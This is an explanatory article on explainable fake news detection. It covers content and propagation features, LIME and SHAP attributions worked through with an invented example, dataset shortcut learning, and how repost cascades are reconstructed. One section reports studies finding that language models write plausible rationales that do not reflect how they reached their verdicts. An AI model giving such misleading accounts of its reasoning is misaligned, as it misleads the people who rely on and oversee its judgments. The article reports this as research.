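# Explainable fake news detection: can the way a story spreads give reasons for a classifier's verdict?

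## What counts as a reason for a fake-news verdict

Fake news detection is a field of machine learning in which researchers train a program, called a classifier, on news stories that people have already checked. The classifier then gives each new story a verdict, usually "fake" or "real". Interest in the field grew around the 2016 United States presidential election. During that campaign, the twenty most-discussed fake election stories drew 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook, while the top twenty stories from 19 major news websites drew 7.4 million, according to a count cited in *A Survey of Fake News* (Zhou and Zafarani, 2020). The usual argument for automating the work is that human fact-checkers cannot keep up with material on that scale.

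A reader who sees a story labeled "fake" will want to know why, and so will a moderator deciding whether to take it down. Most detectors give little explanation, and according to *Fake News Theories* (2026), developers still tune them mainly for predictive performance. Researchers in *explainable* fake news detection try to give a reason for the verdict, and what they achieve depends heavily on what they accept as a reason.

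### Fake news, false news and rumour

*Fake News Detection on Social Media* (Shu, Sliva and colleagues, 2017) defines fake news narrowly as "a news article that is intentionally and verifiably false". This excludes satire, honest mistakes, and conspiracy theories that are hard to confirm or refute. Zhou and Zafarani give both this narrow definition and a broad one, in which fake news is any false news, and news includes claims, speeches and posts as well as articles. They point out that the broad definition fits most existing datasets, which record whether a claim is true but contain little about why anyone published it. The label "fake" in an experiment is therefore rarely evidence of intent.

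Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, use "true news" and "false news" instead of "fake news", a term they call "irredeemably polarized". Politicians had taken to calling any outlet that did not support them fake, so the word no longer indicated whether a story was true. The term also implies wilful distortion, and they make no claims about motives. They count any claim with an assertion in it as news, whoever makes it. Their study followed about 126,000 cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, where a cascade is an original post and all the reposts that descend from it.

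The word "rumour" is also ambiguous. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues, 2017) defines a rumour as information that is unverified when people post it and may well turn out to be true. Other papers use the word only for false claims, and *Rumor Detection on Social Media* (2019) notes that some treat "false rumor" and "fake news" as the same thing. A program called a rumour detector may therefore separate unverified posts from ordinary ones, or false claims from true ones.

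The labels mostly come from fact-checking websites such as PolitiFact and Snopes. Vosoughi and colleagues took theirs from six such sites, which agreed with one another on 95 to 98 per cent of the stories. However, the sites do not use a common scale. PolitiFact has six grades running from "true" to "pants on fire", GossipCop scored celebrity stories from 0 to 10, and Snopes has categories such as "outdated" and "miscaptioned" that do not fit well on a scale from true to false. A two-valued verdict loses these distinctions. A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict how fact-checkers would rate a story, and it learns only from the stories they chose to check.

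A fact-checker's article explains which part of a story is false and how the checker knows, but the dataset keeps only the grade. The explainable detector then has to find its own reason, often from quite different material. Zhou and Zafarani remark that detection research had made little use of fact-checkers' analysis.

### From a story and its sharing record to a label

Shu and colleagues define the task formally. A story *a* has a publisher and some content. Each time an account *u* spreads the story with post *p* at time *t*, the platform records an engagement, the triple (*u*, *p*, *t*). *E* is the set of all these triples. The task is to learn a function *F*: *E* → {0, 1} such that *F*(*a*) = 1 if the story is fake and 0 otherwise. In practice, most classifiers calculate a probability and label the story fake when the probability passes some threshold. The definition also covers a story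 that nobody has shared yet, whose record holds a single entry with the publisher as the user and the time left blank.

Suppose a post says that the mayor of Eastmere has secretly sold the town's reservoir to a bottling company, and links to an article about the sale. Within an hour, 400 accounts repost it, the first after twelve seconds, and sixty people reply. The original post and its reposts make 401 triples. A classifier outputs "fake".

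The classifier may have used two kinds of input. Content features come from the story's words, style and images. One example is the share of emotionally charged words in the Eastmere article. Zhou and Zafarani report that fake political articles contain more emotional words and more swearing than true ones. Propagation features come from how the story spreads. They include the shape and timing of the reposts (such as the twelve-second delay before the first one), the accounts involved, and the wording of the replies, which is not part of the story itself. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction, between "content explanations" and "social explanations", and observe that most explanation research has concentrated on content.

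### The vocabulary of explanation

An *interpretable model* is one simple enough for a person to follow from input to verdict. For Eastmere, such a model might be a single rule that outputs "fake" if more than 300 accounts repost a story in its first hour and the first repost arrives within a minute. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, calls only the simplest models "entirely interpretable", such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with few terms.

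A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a second procedure run on an existing opaque model. Suppose a neural network gives the Eastmere story a 0.9 probability of being fake. Another program deletes the repost times, reruns the network, finds that the probability has dropped to 0.55, and reports the early burst of reposts as the reason. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) describes post-hoc methods as the dominant approach in the field and names LIME and SHAP as foundational. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, and SHAP divides the output among the input features.

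Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers one verdict, for example that the model classified the Eastmere story as fake largely because of its early burst. A *global* explanation summarises a model's behaviour over many stories. It might be that, across ten thousand stories including Eastmere, the delay before the first repost affects the output more than any other feature. Neither kind can replace the other. For example, the feature that matters most on average may have played no part in the Eastmere verdict.

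The remaining two terms, *faithfulness* and *plausibility*, matter most. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, whatever the model did. If the early burst drove the network's output, an explanation that names the burst is faithful. The explanation "the article gives no source for the sale" is plausible, but it is entirely unfaithful if the network never received the article's text.

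Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome. They add that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading explanations, since a person who already understood the model would not need one, so the test has to involve the model. One common test is to erase the inputs that an explanation names as important and check whether the verdict changes. They expect no method to pass every such test, because explanations simplify the model's reasoning, and they ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is instead of declaring it faithful or not.

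Interpretable models may not escape the problem. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build models they can understand in the first place, because explaining an opaque one afterwards tends to prolong bad practice. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious, writing that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to verify. Their example is attention, the learned weights by which some neural networks average their inputs. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on whether they reflect how the network reaches its output.

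### Three jobs for one sentence

A sentence printed under a verdict can explain why the model gave the label, give evidence that the claim is false, or help a person decide what to believe or do.

In the Eastmere case, "the score rested mainly on the burst of early reposts" explains why the model gave the label. "The land registry still lists the town as owner of the reservoir" is evidence against the claim, and it would be equally strong if the classifier had no access to the registry. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the computer scientist Camburu that distinguishes accurately describing a model's decision process from giving sound arguments for the right answer, which don't depend on any model. So a faithful explanation of a correct verdict may have no bearing on whether the story is true.

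To find out whether an explanation helps people decide, researchers have to show people stories with and without it and compare how well they judge. An explanation can help without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its output is correct and random punctuation marks whenever its output is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, although no highlight has anything to do with how the system reached its output.

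Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes work on fact-checking, likewise treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility as separate qualities that each need their own evaluation. None of the three covers evidence. Plausibility comes closest, but it measures whether an explanation appears coherent and understandable, so a fluent bad argument can score well. Fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) asked for explanations that trace the model's reasoning, point to specific evidence and flag what remains uncertain.

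Existing systems suit different jobs. *Explainable Fake News Detection*, a textbook section by Shu, describes DeClarE, which collects web articles reporting on a claim, weights the words in each article by their relevance to the claim, scores how strongly each article supports it, and averages the scores. A reader can open those articles and look for evidence. The section also presents social media users' replies as an alternative source of explanation, but a reader will mostly find reactions there.

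### What a repost count has that a hidden unit lacks

In *Hierarchical Propagation Networks for Fake News Detection*, Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2019) tried to detect fake news using features of a story's spread that people can interpret. Earlier researchers had fed the timing of posts into recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step. The features these networks learned helped detection, but they were "not interpretable", and nobody could explain why they helped. So Shu and colleagues calculated features with a clear meaning, such as the average delay between a post and its first repost, or the fraction of posts that anyone reposted. Classifiers using these features were more accurate than classifiers using two standard sets of features from the article's text.

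Facts about how a story spread are attractive as reasons because readers can understand and check them. If the reason given is "Four hundred accounts reposted this within an hour", anyone with access to the record can count the accounts again. A resident of Eastmere can compare the number with the usual reach of town news and find it odd, or object that a national newspaper had linked to the story that morning. Readers can't do this with "Hidden unit 37 had the value 0.82", and after retraining, unit 37 may respond to something else. A hoaxer can also rewrite an article to sound sober, and Zhou and Zafarani consider propagation-based methods harder to defeat in that way.

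Meaningful input features do not make a classifier's whole calculation readable. Shu and colleagues got their best overall results from a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and a person who understands every feature may still be unable to follow how the trees combine them.

A more serious doubt is that the repost count is a fact about the audience. Whether the mayor sold the reservoir depends on contracts and registry entries, which four hundred reposts don't change. People share stories for many reasons that have little to do with truth. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories in their data were more novel than true ones and that people were more likely to repost novel information, though they don't claim that novelty causes the reposting. If novelty is even part of the explanation, a surprising true story could spread in the same way as a surprising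 false one.

The same trace can point toward fake news in one dataset and real news in another. In the PolitiFact data that Shu and colleagues used, fake stories averaged about 775 posts and reposts, and real ones about 1,205. In their GossipCop data the order reversed, with averages of 272 for fake stories and 109 for real ones. Both differences were statistically significant. A high count would therefore be a reason to suspect a piece of celebrity gossip but to trust a political story, so readers can't interpret the count without knowing which kind of story it describes.

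Some replies bear directly on the claim, as when one of the sixty people replying to the Eastmere post might link to the registry entry. Taken together, though, replies and supporting posts show what people believe. Zubiaga and colleagues recount a study of three false rumours after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, in which supporting posts outnumbered challenging posts by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1. After the 2010 earthquake in Chile, the ratio for false rumours was about 1 to 1, so a crowd's agreement meant very different things in the two cases. Some definitions of an explanation still include the crowd's belief. In *dEFEND*, a system that ranks replies as reasons, Shu, Cui and colleagues (2019) define how explanatory a comment is by how far users believe the story to be fake or real.

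Content features do not automatically give better reasons than spread features. Gong and colleagues imagine the statement that the COVID-19 pandemic has "deeply shaken our world". A content explanation might be that the statement is misleading because its wording is emotional, while a social explanation might be that it is true because trusted health forums shared it widely. These reasons concern the writer's style and the readers, and neither involves checking whether the statement is true.

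A fact about a story's audience is evidence about its claim if audiences behave that way more often when claims are false, just as a fever is evidence of infection. A classifier's explanation should therefore say "stories that spread like this one are more often false" instead of "False, because 400 accounts reposted it in an hour". Even that explanation holds only if somebody has measured the difference on stories of the same kind.

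## Why text classifiers are hard to read

To see why a hidden unit has no meaning that a reader could check, it helps to follow one headline through a text classifier.

### From a headline to a score

Suppose the Eastmere article has the headline "Reservoir secretly sold". *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* describes a small network, built with about 45,000 news articles, that could classify it.

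A program first replaces each word with its position in a list of the corpus's 20,000 most common words. Words not on the list, probably including "Eastmere", all get the same placeholder. The network then looks up each word's vector, a list of 128 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, along with all the others in the network, so that the final scores match the labels as often as possible.

Next, 128 filters slide along the text. Each filter takes the vectors of five neighbouring words (640 numbers in all), multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Averaging each filter's outputs over the whole article leaves 128 numbers. A final layer weights and adds these, then converts the result to a probability that the article is true, so a score of 0.1 means "fake".

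Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models, mix the words more thoroughly. Each layer replaces every word's vector with a blend of the vectors around it, in proportions set by attention weights. After several layers, the vector for "secretly" also carries information about "reservoir" and the rest of the article. A later section covers the dispute over whether these weights can serve as reasons for a verdict.

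Nobody decided what each of the 128 numbers that reach the small network's final layer should stand for. Training rewards only a correct final score, so an idea such as secrecy may be spread over forty of the numbers, each of which also responds to other things. Their order is also arbitrary, so swapping the filters that produce the 57th and 90th numbers, along with their weights in the final layer, would leave every score the same. Researchers can sometimes work out afterwards what one of the numbers responds to, but the answer applies only to that network.

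### Features that people named in advance

Older detectors often used named features of the text. The program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) counts words in categories such as anger or certainty. Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) describes a text as a tree of named relations between passages, such as evidence or contrast, and a classifier can use the frequency of each relation. A moderator can understand "this article has three times the usual share of anger words" without knowing anything about the classifier.

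Detectors that use these features are often less accurate than those that learn their own. Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao (2021), in *Explainable Tsetlin Machine framework for fake news detection with credibility score assessment*, compare many text-based detectors on the same two collections of fact-checked stories that Shu and colleagues used. On PolitiFact stories, RST features gave 61 per cent accuracy, LIWC features 77 per cent and BERT 88 per cent. On GossipCop stories, the figures were 53, 74 and 85 per cent. Learned features were not always more accurate, since one convolutional network (the type with sliding filters) reached only 65 per cent on PolitiFact. Many of the figures come from earlier papers, so small differences mean little, but BERT led LIWC by about eleven points on both collections. LIWC and RST are also the two sets of text features that Shu and colleagues' propagation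 features outperformed.

Bhattarai and colleagues' own model, a Tsetlin Machine, is readable and still comes close to BERT, scoring 87 per cent on PolitiFact and 84 per cent on GossipCop. It learns rules about which words an article contains and lacks, and each rule that fits the article votes "fake" or "true". A person can read any one of these rules, but the model has 10,000 of them.

### How LIME and SHAP assign a verdict to words

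The usual way to explain an opaque network's verdict is to edit the text and record how the score changes. LIME and SHAP, introduced in the previous section, both do this without using anything inside the network.

Suppose a classifier receives only the headline, and a program blanks out some of the words. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Words left in | Probability of "fake" |
|---|---|
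| none | 0.40 |
| reservoir | 0.40 |
| secretly | 0.58 |
| sold | 0.46 |
| reservoir, secretly | 0.64 |
| reservoir, sold | 0.46 |
| secretly, sold | 0.82 |
| reservoir, secretly, sold | 0.88 |

The simplest method is to delete one word at a time from the full headline. Deleting "secretly" lowers the probability by 0.42, "sold" by 0.24, and "reservoir" by 0.06. These drops add up to 0.72, although the headline raises the probability by only 0.48 over a blank one. "Secretly" and "sold" together have more effect than the sum of their separate effects, and this method counts the extra effect twice because deleting either word removes it.

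SHAP avoids the double counting by averaging each word's contribution over every order in which the words can be added. "Secretly" adds 0.18 if it comes first, 0.24 if it comes after "reservoir" alone, 0.36 after "sold" alone, and 0.42 if it comes last. It comes first in two of the six possible orders and last in two, so its share is (2 × 0.18 + 0.24 + 0.36 + 2 × 0.42) / 6 = 0.30. The same calculation gives "sold" 0.15 and "reservoir" 0.03, and the shares add up to exactly 0.48. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that this is the only additive division that meets three conditions: the shares must sum to the score, an absent word must get zero, and a word's share must not fall when the model changes to depend on it more.

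*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple formula with one weight per word. LIME makes versions of the text with random words removed, gets the classifier's score for each, and finds the weights that best reproduce those scores, giving more importance to versions close to the original. If LIME used each of the eight versions above once and halved a version's importance for every missing word, the weights would be 0.34 for "secretly", 0.18 for "sold" and 0.04 for "reservoir".

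| Word | Drop when deleted | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| secretly | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| sold | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| reservoir | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

All three methods rank the words in the same order here, but LIME's formula gives the full headline a score of 0.85, while the classifier gave it 0.88. Lundberg and Lee trace such mismatches to LIME's settings, which its designers chose by rule of thumb.

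A real article has too many masked versions to test them all. Each word can be kept or masked, so three words have eight versions, twenty have over a million, and a 750-word article has far more. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* therefore estimated SHAP values from only 100 masked versions of each article, and used about 1,000 for LIME. Masking also produces texts unlike anything in the training data, which can distort the network's behaviour. SHAP did best on a recurrent network, while Integrated Gradients did best on the convolutional one. Integrated Gradients tracks how the score changes as the input moves gradually from a blank text to the article.

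Like any faithful explanation, even a perfect attribution would describe only the classifier.

### What the highlighted words track

The words that matter most to a text classifier are often clues to where the text came from. In an early example from outside the news, Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

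The same thing happens with fake news. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited ISOT, the corpus that *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* used to compare explanation methods. All the real articles in ISOT come from Reuters, and the fake ones come from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2 per cent of the real articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. A classifier that used only the corpus's subject field, not the text, made no mistakes.

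Removing the subject field, the agency's name and duplicate articles barely helped. A simple word-based classifier still scored 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that are flagged. Its strongest words for "real" included "said", "factbox" and the names of weekdays, which are newswire conventions. Its strongest words for "fake" included "video", "featured image" and "getty images", which are habits of web publishing. The score was still 0.93 after Verma deleted the thousand most influential words, because the classifier had learned a house style that runs through the whole text.

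Verma then tested classifiers trained on ISOT on 1,267 short political claims from LIAR, all checked by PolitiFact. Given one false and one true claim, they gave the false one the higher score 54 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. LIAR's claims are much shorter than ISOT's articles, which may explain some of the failure. More powerful models don't seem to solve the problem. When Verma tested on topics missing from the training data, and kept the share of fake articles constant, the simple classifier's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.94, while that of DistilBERT, a small transformer, fell from 0.999 to 0.69. ISOT has no pairs of true and false stories from the same publisher, so a model can do well on it by learning to recognise publishers instead of learning what separates true stories from false ones.

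Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers, in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, found a similar effect in a dataset that labels articles from 260 outlets by each outlet's reputation. DistilBERT was right 91 per cent of the time when the test articles came from outlets in the training data, and 75 per cent when they came from new outlets. A plain word-based model fell from 84 to 74 per cent, so DistilBERT's lead shrank from about seven points to about one.

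Some of the words that text classifiers rely on name a story's topic. In Bhattarai and colleagues' readable model, "trump" was the most frequent word in the rules for fake PolitiFact stories, while "congress" and "tax" were the most frequent in the rules for true ones. For fake celebrity stories, the most frequent words were "source" and "insider". The researchers stress that the model does not treat every story about Trump as fake, because each rule combines several words. Still, a reader who saw "trump" highlighted would learn little about whether the story was false.

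Highlighting can also be very useful to developers, even when the highlighted words are bad reasons for a reader. González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, applied SHAP to a transformer that scored 98 per cent on tweets about COVID-19, and found that the model gave heavy weight to web links, "cdc" and "southern". They removed the links, hashtags and emoticons, replaced names with their categories (so that "California" became "location"), and retrained the model. Its performance on other datasets improved by 66 per cent on average, with little loss on the original one.

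### Where SHAP and a readable model disagreed

Nobody can check a list of highlighted words against the true reasons of an opaque network. Bašić and colleagues therefore applied SHAP to a logistic regression, which they could inspect because it multiplies each word's value by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. They ranked words and phrases by the size of their coefficients, and separately by average SHAP value across all articles. Only 18 appeared in the top 50 of both rankings.

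SHAP's list left out almost all the news outlets. The Associated Press ("ap") ranked 7th by coefficient, Natural News 9th and Breitbart 30th, but none made SHAP's top fifty. SHAP's list instead contained many grammatical words, including "the", which ranked 6,557th by coefficient. Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP misses source bias and may not suit text.

Part of the disagreement has a simpler explanation. For a linear model whose inputs are independent, Lundberg and Lee show that a word's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value in this article and its average value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outlet's name has a coefficient of 8 and a value of 0.1 in one article out of a hundred, and is absent from the rest. It contributes 0.79 to that article's score, but its contributions across all hundred articles average 0.016, ignoring sign. If "the"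 has a coefficient of 0.5 and typically differs from its average by 0.05, its contributions average 0.025, so it ranks above the outlet's name by average SHAP value despite its smaller coefficient. SHAP could still highlight the outlet's name in the one article where it decided the verdict.

Bašić and colleagues also found that the same word was the top reason for "reliable" in one article and for "unreliable" in another. They call this impossible, but the formula allows it, because a word that an article uses less than average contributes with the opposite sign. A reader could hardly guess this from seeing the word coloured. Anyone using SHAP's overall ranking to check a model for source bias would also have missed the most important fact about the model. In one DistilBERT verdict they examined, ten of the top twenty features were punctuation marks.

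### When the model writes its own explanation

Language models can now give a verdict and a paragraph of reasons, which reads much better than a list of words, but the paragraph may have little to do with how the model reached the verdict. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests this by finding which concepts in a question most affect a model's answer, then checking whether the model's explanation mentions them. It found plausible but unfaithful explanations in tests on three language models and two question-answering datasets. The datasets did not consist of news stories, but the test is not specific to question answering.

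Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, had large language models write step-by-step rationales for fact-checked claims, then deleted one step at a time and measured how the probability of the verdict changed. In rationales for correct verdicts, about 43 per cent of the steps made the verdict less likely, and most steps had almost no effect. Rationales for wrong verdicts were much the same, at 42 per cent, so the steps supported correct verdicts no more consistently than wrong ones.

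They also counted how many of the strongest steps were needed to match the full rationale's support for the verdict. Two steps were enough in 2.8 per cent of cases, and four or fewer in 12.9 per cent, although people can often dismiss a claim on one or two key facts. Longer rationales were not better. Models trained to reason at length wrote more steps and labelled more claims fake, because a single step describing a fault in the claim could change the verdict.

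A separate, smaller language model calculated these probabilities, so the test measures how well the written steps support the verdict. This is a weaker property than faithfulness because it does not establish what led the original model to its answer. Faithfulness remains difficult to measure, and Sun examines in one study of the thesis whether the existing measures for step-by-step reasoning are reliable.

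### Tying the explanation to evidence

One response is to stop the language model from inventing reasons. *Verifiable by construction*, by Shupta, Radiuk and colleagues, describes a system in which small programs calculate features of an article, such as its sentiment or its share of quoted text, and record the passages that produced each number. A conventional classifier gives the verdict, and SHAP picks out the most influential features. A language model then receives those features with their passages and has to describe them without adding anything.

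The passages behind an explanation do affect the classifier's confidence. Deleting the three passages lowered it by 0.213 on LIAR, while deleting random passages of the same length lowered it by 0.086. The gap was similar on PolitiFact and GossipCop. However, 68 per cent of explanations on LIAR cited a name or number from the article, and only 54 per cent did on GossipCop. The explanation also still depends on SHAP's approximation of a classifier that is not itself readable, so calling it "verifiable by construction" overstates the case. The features also transferred poorly, as a classifier trained on GossipCop was right about only 57 per cent of PolitiFact stories.

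More importantly, the evidence consists of passages from the article being checked. For Eastmere, the system might quote three emotional sentences and report that they pushed the score towards "fake". A reader could confirm that the sentences are there, but would need a source outside the article, such as the web pages that the DeClarE system collects, to find out who owns the reservoir.

*REFLEX* (2025) describes a fact-checking system that uses no external evidence, because retrieved material and exchanges between several models can introduce hallucinations, or made-up content. This is a reasonable concern about performance, but readers can follow a citation and find that it is wrong, which they can't do when the system gives no source.

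### What only the text contains

Despite these problems, content methods have an advantage over sharing records because only the text contains the claim. The article names the mayor, the reservoir and the buyer, and a fact-checker can use those details to decide which registry to search. Four hundred repost times would not show what the article was about. The text is also available before anyone shares it. As Verma points out, the failures on ISOT come from a badly built corpus, so they do not prove that text classifiers can never learn anything about truth.

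Propagation features have an advantage in that people can name and describe them, but LIWC categories and the Tsetlin Machine's words have names too, and "trump" still became a reason. To do better, a propagation reason would have to keep its meaning when the publisher, topic and dataset change, a test the text classifiers failed. Propagation reasons could easily fail it too. If a dataset's false stories come mostly from a few sites with devoted followers, a fast burst of reposts may only identify those followers, and the classifier will have learned to recognise publishers again.

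## From a list of reposts to a tree with measurements

The sharing record for the Eastmere story holds 401 entries, each with an account, a post and a time. Supporting a reason such as "the story passed from person to person through a long chain" also requires knowing which account each reposter got the story from. Platforms rarely publish this information, so researchers infer it. This inference, called cascade reconstruction, affects several of the measurements that classifiers take as input and that an explanation may quote.

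### What the platform hands over

Outside researchers usually get their data through an API, which lets a program request records from a platform. Twitter's API credited every repost to the author of the original post, as Vosoughi and colleagues explain in their supplement, although people often repost somebody else's repost. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) reports that X (the renamed Twitter), Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads typically do the same, while Facebook and Instagram provide only totals. A common definition of a cascade, given in *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2021), also omits who reposted from whom. It defines a cascade as a set of pairs, each giving an account and the time at which it took part.

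A diagram of such a record is always a star, with the original poster in the centre and a line to each reposter. Any other post with 400 reposts gives the same 400-line star as the Eastmere post, whether the reposters all saw the original or passed it along one by one.

A story can also have more than one cascade. If ten residents of Eastmere each post the link independently, they start ten cascades. The 2,448 rumours that Vosoughi and colleagues followed produced 126,285 cascades, an average of about 52 each. The measurements below describe a single cascade, so a long chain in one is little evidence of how the story spread in the others.

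### Four measurements on six accounts

Suppose account A posts the Eastmere link, and B, C, D, E and F repost it in that order. Vosoughi and colleagues use four measurements:

- *Size* is the number of accounts in the cascade, here six.
- *Depth* is the number of steps from the original post to the account farthest from it.
- *Maximum breadth* is the largest number of accounts at any one depth.
- *Structural virality* is the average distance between all pairs of accounts, where the distance *d*(*i*, *j*) is the number of links on the shortest path between accounts *i* and *j*.

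For a cascade of *n* accounts, the formula for structural virality is

*v* = [1 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ *d*(*i*, *j*)

The double sum and *n*(*n* − 1) both count each pair twice, so we can add up the distances over the 15 different pairs and divide by 15.

In the platform's version, all five reposters link to A, so the depth is 1 and the maximum breadth is 5. The five pairs that include A are one link apart, and the other ten are two links apart because they connect through A. The distances add up to 25, so the structural virality is 25/15 = 1.67.

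Now suppose A reached B, C and D, B reached E, and E reached F. The depth and maximum breadth are both 3. Five pairs are one link apart, five are two apart, three are three apart, and two (C with F, and D with F) are four apart. The distances add up to 32, so the structural virality is 32/15 = 2.13.

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, introduced structural virality to distinguish a broadcast, in which one account reaches nearly everybody, from spread through many small steps. They borrowed the formula from mathematical chemistry. A star of any size scores just under 2, so a bigger broadcast hardly scores higher than a small one. Depth is a worse guide because one stray chain can change it greatly. If 390 of the 400 Eastmere reposters got the link from the original poster and the other ten formed a single chain, the depth would be 10 instead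 of 1, but the structural virality would rise only from 2.0 to 2.2. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that two big broadcasts joined by one long path score high, although few people would call that pattern viral.

### Inferring the source from follower links

Vosoughi and colleagues reconstructed their trees with time-inferred diffusion, a method that uses the time of each repost and the list of who follows whom. If the reposter follows the original poster, the original poster keeps the credit. If the reposter instead follows someone who had already reposted, that earlier reposter gets the credit. In the six-account example, B, C and D follow A, while E follows only B and F follows only E, so the method produces the second tree, with a depth of 3.

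The follower links also have to have existed at the time of the repost, which researchers must infer for old posts. Twitter's API listed an account's followers with the most recent first, and the researchers knew when each follower had joined Twitter. If U1 started following the account before U2 did, and U1 joined Twitter in 2012, then U2 cannot have started following it before 2012. This gives the earliest possible date for each link, but the real date may be years later.

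Some reposters follow several accounts that could be the source. Goel and colleagues studied links to web pages, which people often posted again without using the repost button. When such a post gave no credit, they treated the followed account that had posted the link most recently as the source. *Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers* (2024) also chooses the most recent candidate, and uses this rule to build about 4.88 million repost cascades. The paper describes the rule as an approximation, based on the researchers' inference about how Twitter's algorithm worked at the time.

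Different rules can produce different trees from the same data. If D follows both A and C, for example, D's source is A under time-inferred diffusion but C under the most-recent rule. With the most-recent rule, the six accounts form a single line, D–C–A–B–E–F, with A in the middle.

| | Platform's star | Time-inferred | Most recent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Depth | 1 | 3 | 3 |
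| Maximum breadth | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Structural virality | 1.67 | 2.13 | 2.33 |

A tree of six accounts can have a structural virality of at most 2.33, so one ambiguous repost was enough to raise this cascade's value to the maximum.

Goel and colleagues estimated that they had found the right source for about 95 per cent of posts. In their data, 65 per cent of posts used Twitter's repost button and another 10 per cent named a source in the text, and they considered the source almost certainly correct in both cases. The other 25 per cent gave no credit. To estimate their accuracy on these, they applied the most-recent rule to posts made with the button, and it picked the expected source 79 per cent of the time. However, the expected source was itself partly inferred, since they used the follower list to work out which account had brought the post into the reposter's feed. The data are also from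 2011 and 2012, when a post appeared in a person's feed only once, however many friends had reposted it.

Even at 95 per cent accuracy per link, a long chain is more likely than a single link to contain an error. If errors were independent, a chain of ten links would be entirely correct about 60 per cent of the time. At 79 per cent accuracy per link, it would be entirely correct about 9 per cent of the time.

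### Giving every earlier account a probability

DeVerna and colleagues use probabilistic diffusion inference, which treats every account that posted or reposted earlier as a possible source and does not use follower links. It gives each account a probability by assuming that people are more likely to repost from accounts with many followers and to repost something that appeared recently.

For a given reposter, the follower probability of candidate *j* is its share of all the candidates' followers:

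*p*(followers) = *F*(*j*) / Σₖ *F*(*k*)

The recency probability depends on Δ(*j*), the number of seconds between the candidate's post and the repost. It falls off as a power of the delay:

*p*(recency) = Δ(*j*)^(−α) / Σₖ Δ(*k*)^(−α)

A larger α favours recent posts more strongly. A weight γ between 0 and 1 then combines the two:

*p* = γ × *p*(followers) + (1 − γ) × *p*(recency)

In an invented example, account F reposts a story ten minutes after A posted it and one minute after E reposted it. B, C and D reposted it five minutes, three minutes twenty seconds, and two minutes before F, respectively. A has 10,000 followers, E has 1,000, and B, C and D have 1,000 between them. A's follower probability is therefore 10,000/12,000 = 0.83, and E's is 0.08. With α = 2, the recency probabilities are almost the reverse, at 0.01 for A and 0.72 for E.

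| γ | Probability that F's source was A | Probability that F's source was E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

F is most likely at the end of a chain when γ is 0.25, but most likely got the story directly from A when γ is 0.75. The record does not show which value is right. The method then draws a source for each reposter at random according to these probabilities, and repeating the draw gives many possible trees for the same cascade.

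DeVerna and colleagues wanted to find out how much the choice of method affects the results. They do not present this method as more accurate than time-inferred diffusion. Checking the accuracy of either would require data on who really got a post from whom, and no such data exist.

### How much the trees disagree

DeVerna and colleagues tested this on the widely reused Twitter rumour dataset from Vosoughi and colleagues. Of its roughly 126,000 cascades, 84,221 had no reposts. Removing these and another 1,242 that lacked follower counts left 40,839, of which 28,062 contained three or more accounts. Only these 28,062 need inference, because the reposter in a cascade of two has only one possible source. The dispute over reconstruction therefore concerns less than a quarter of the cascades, but these include all the large ones, which someone might want to call viral.

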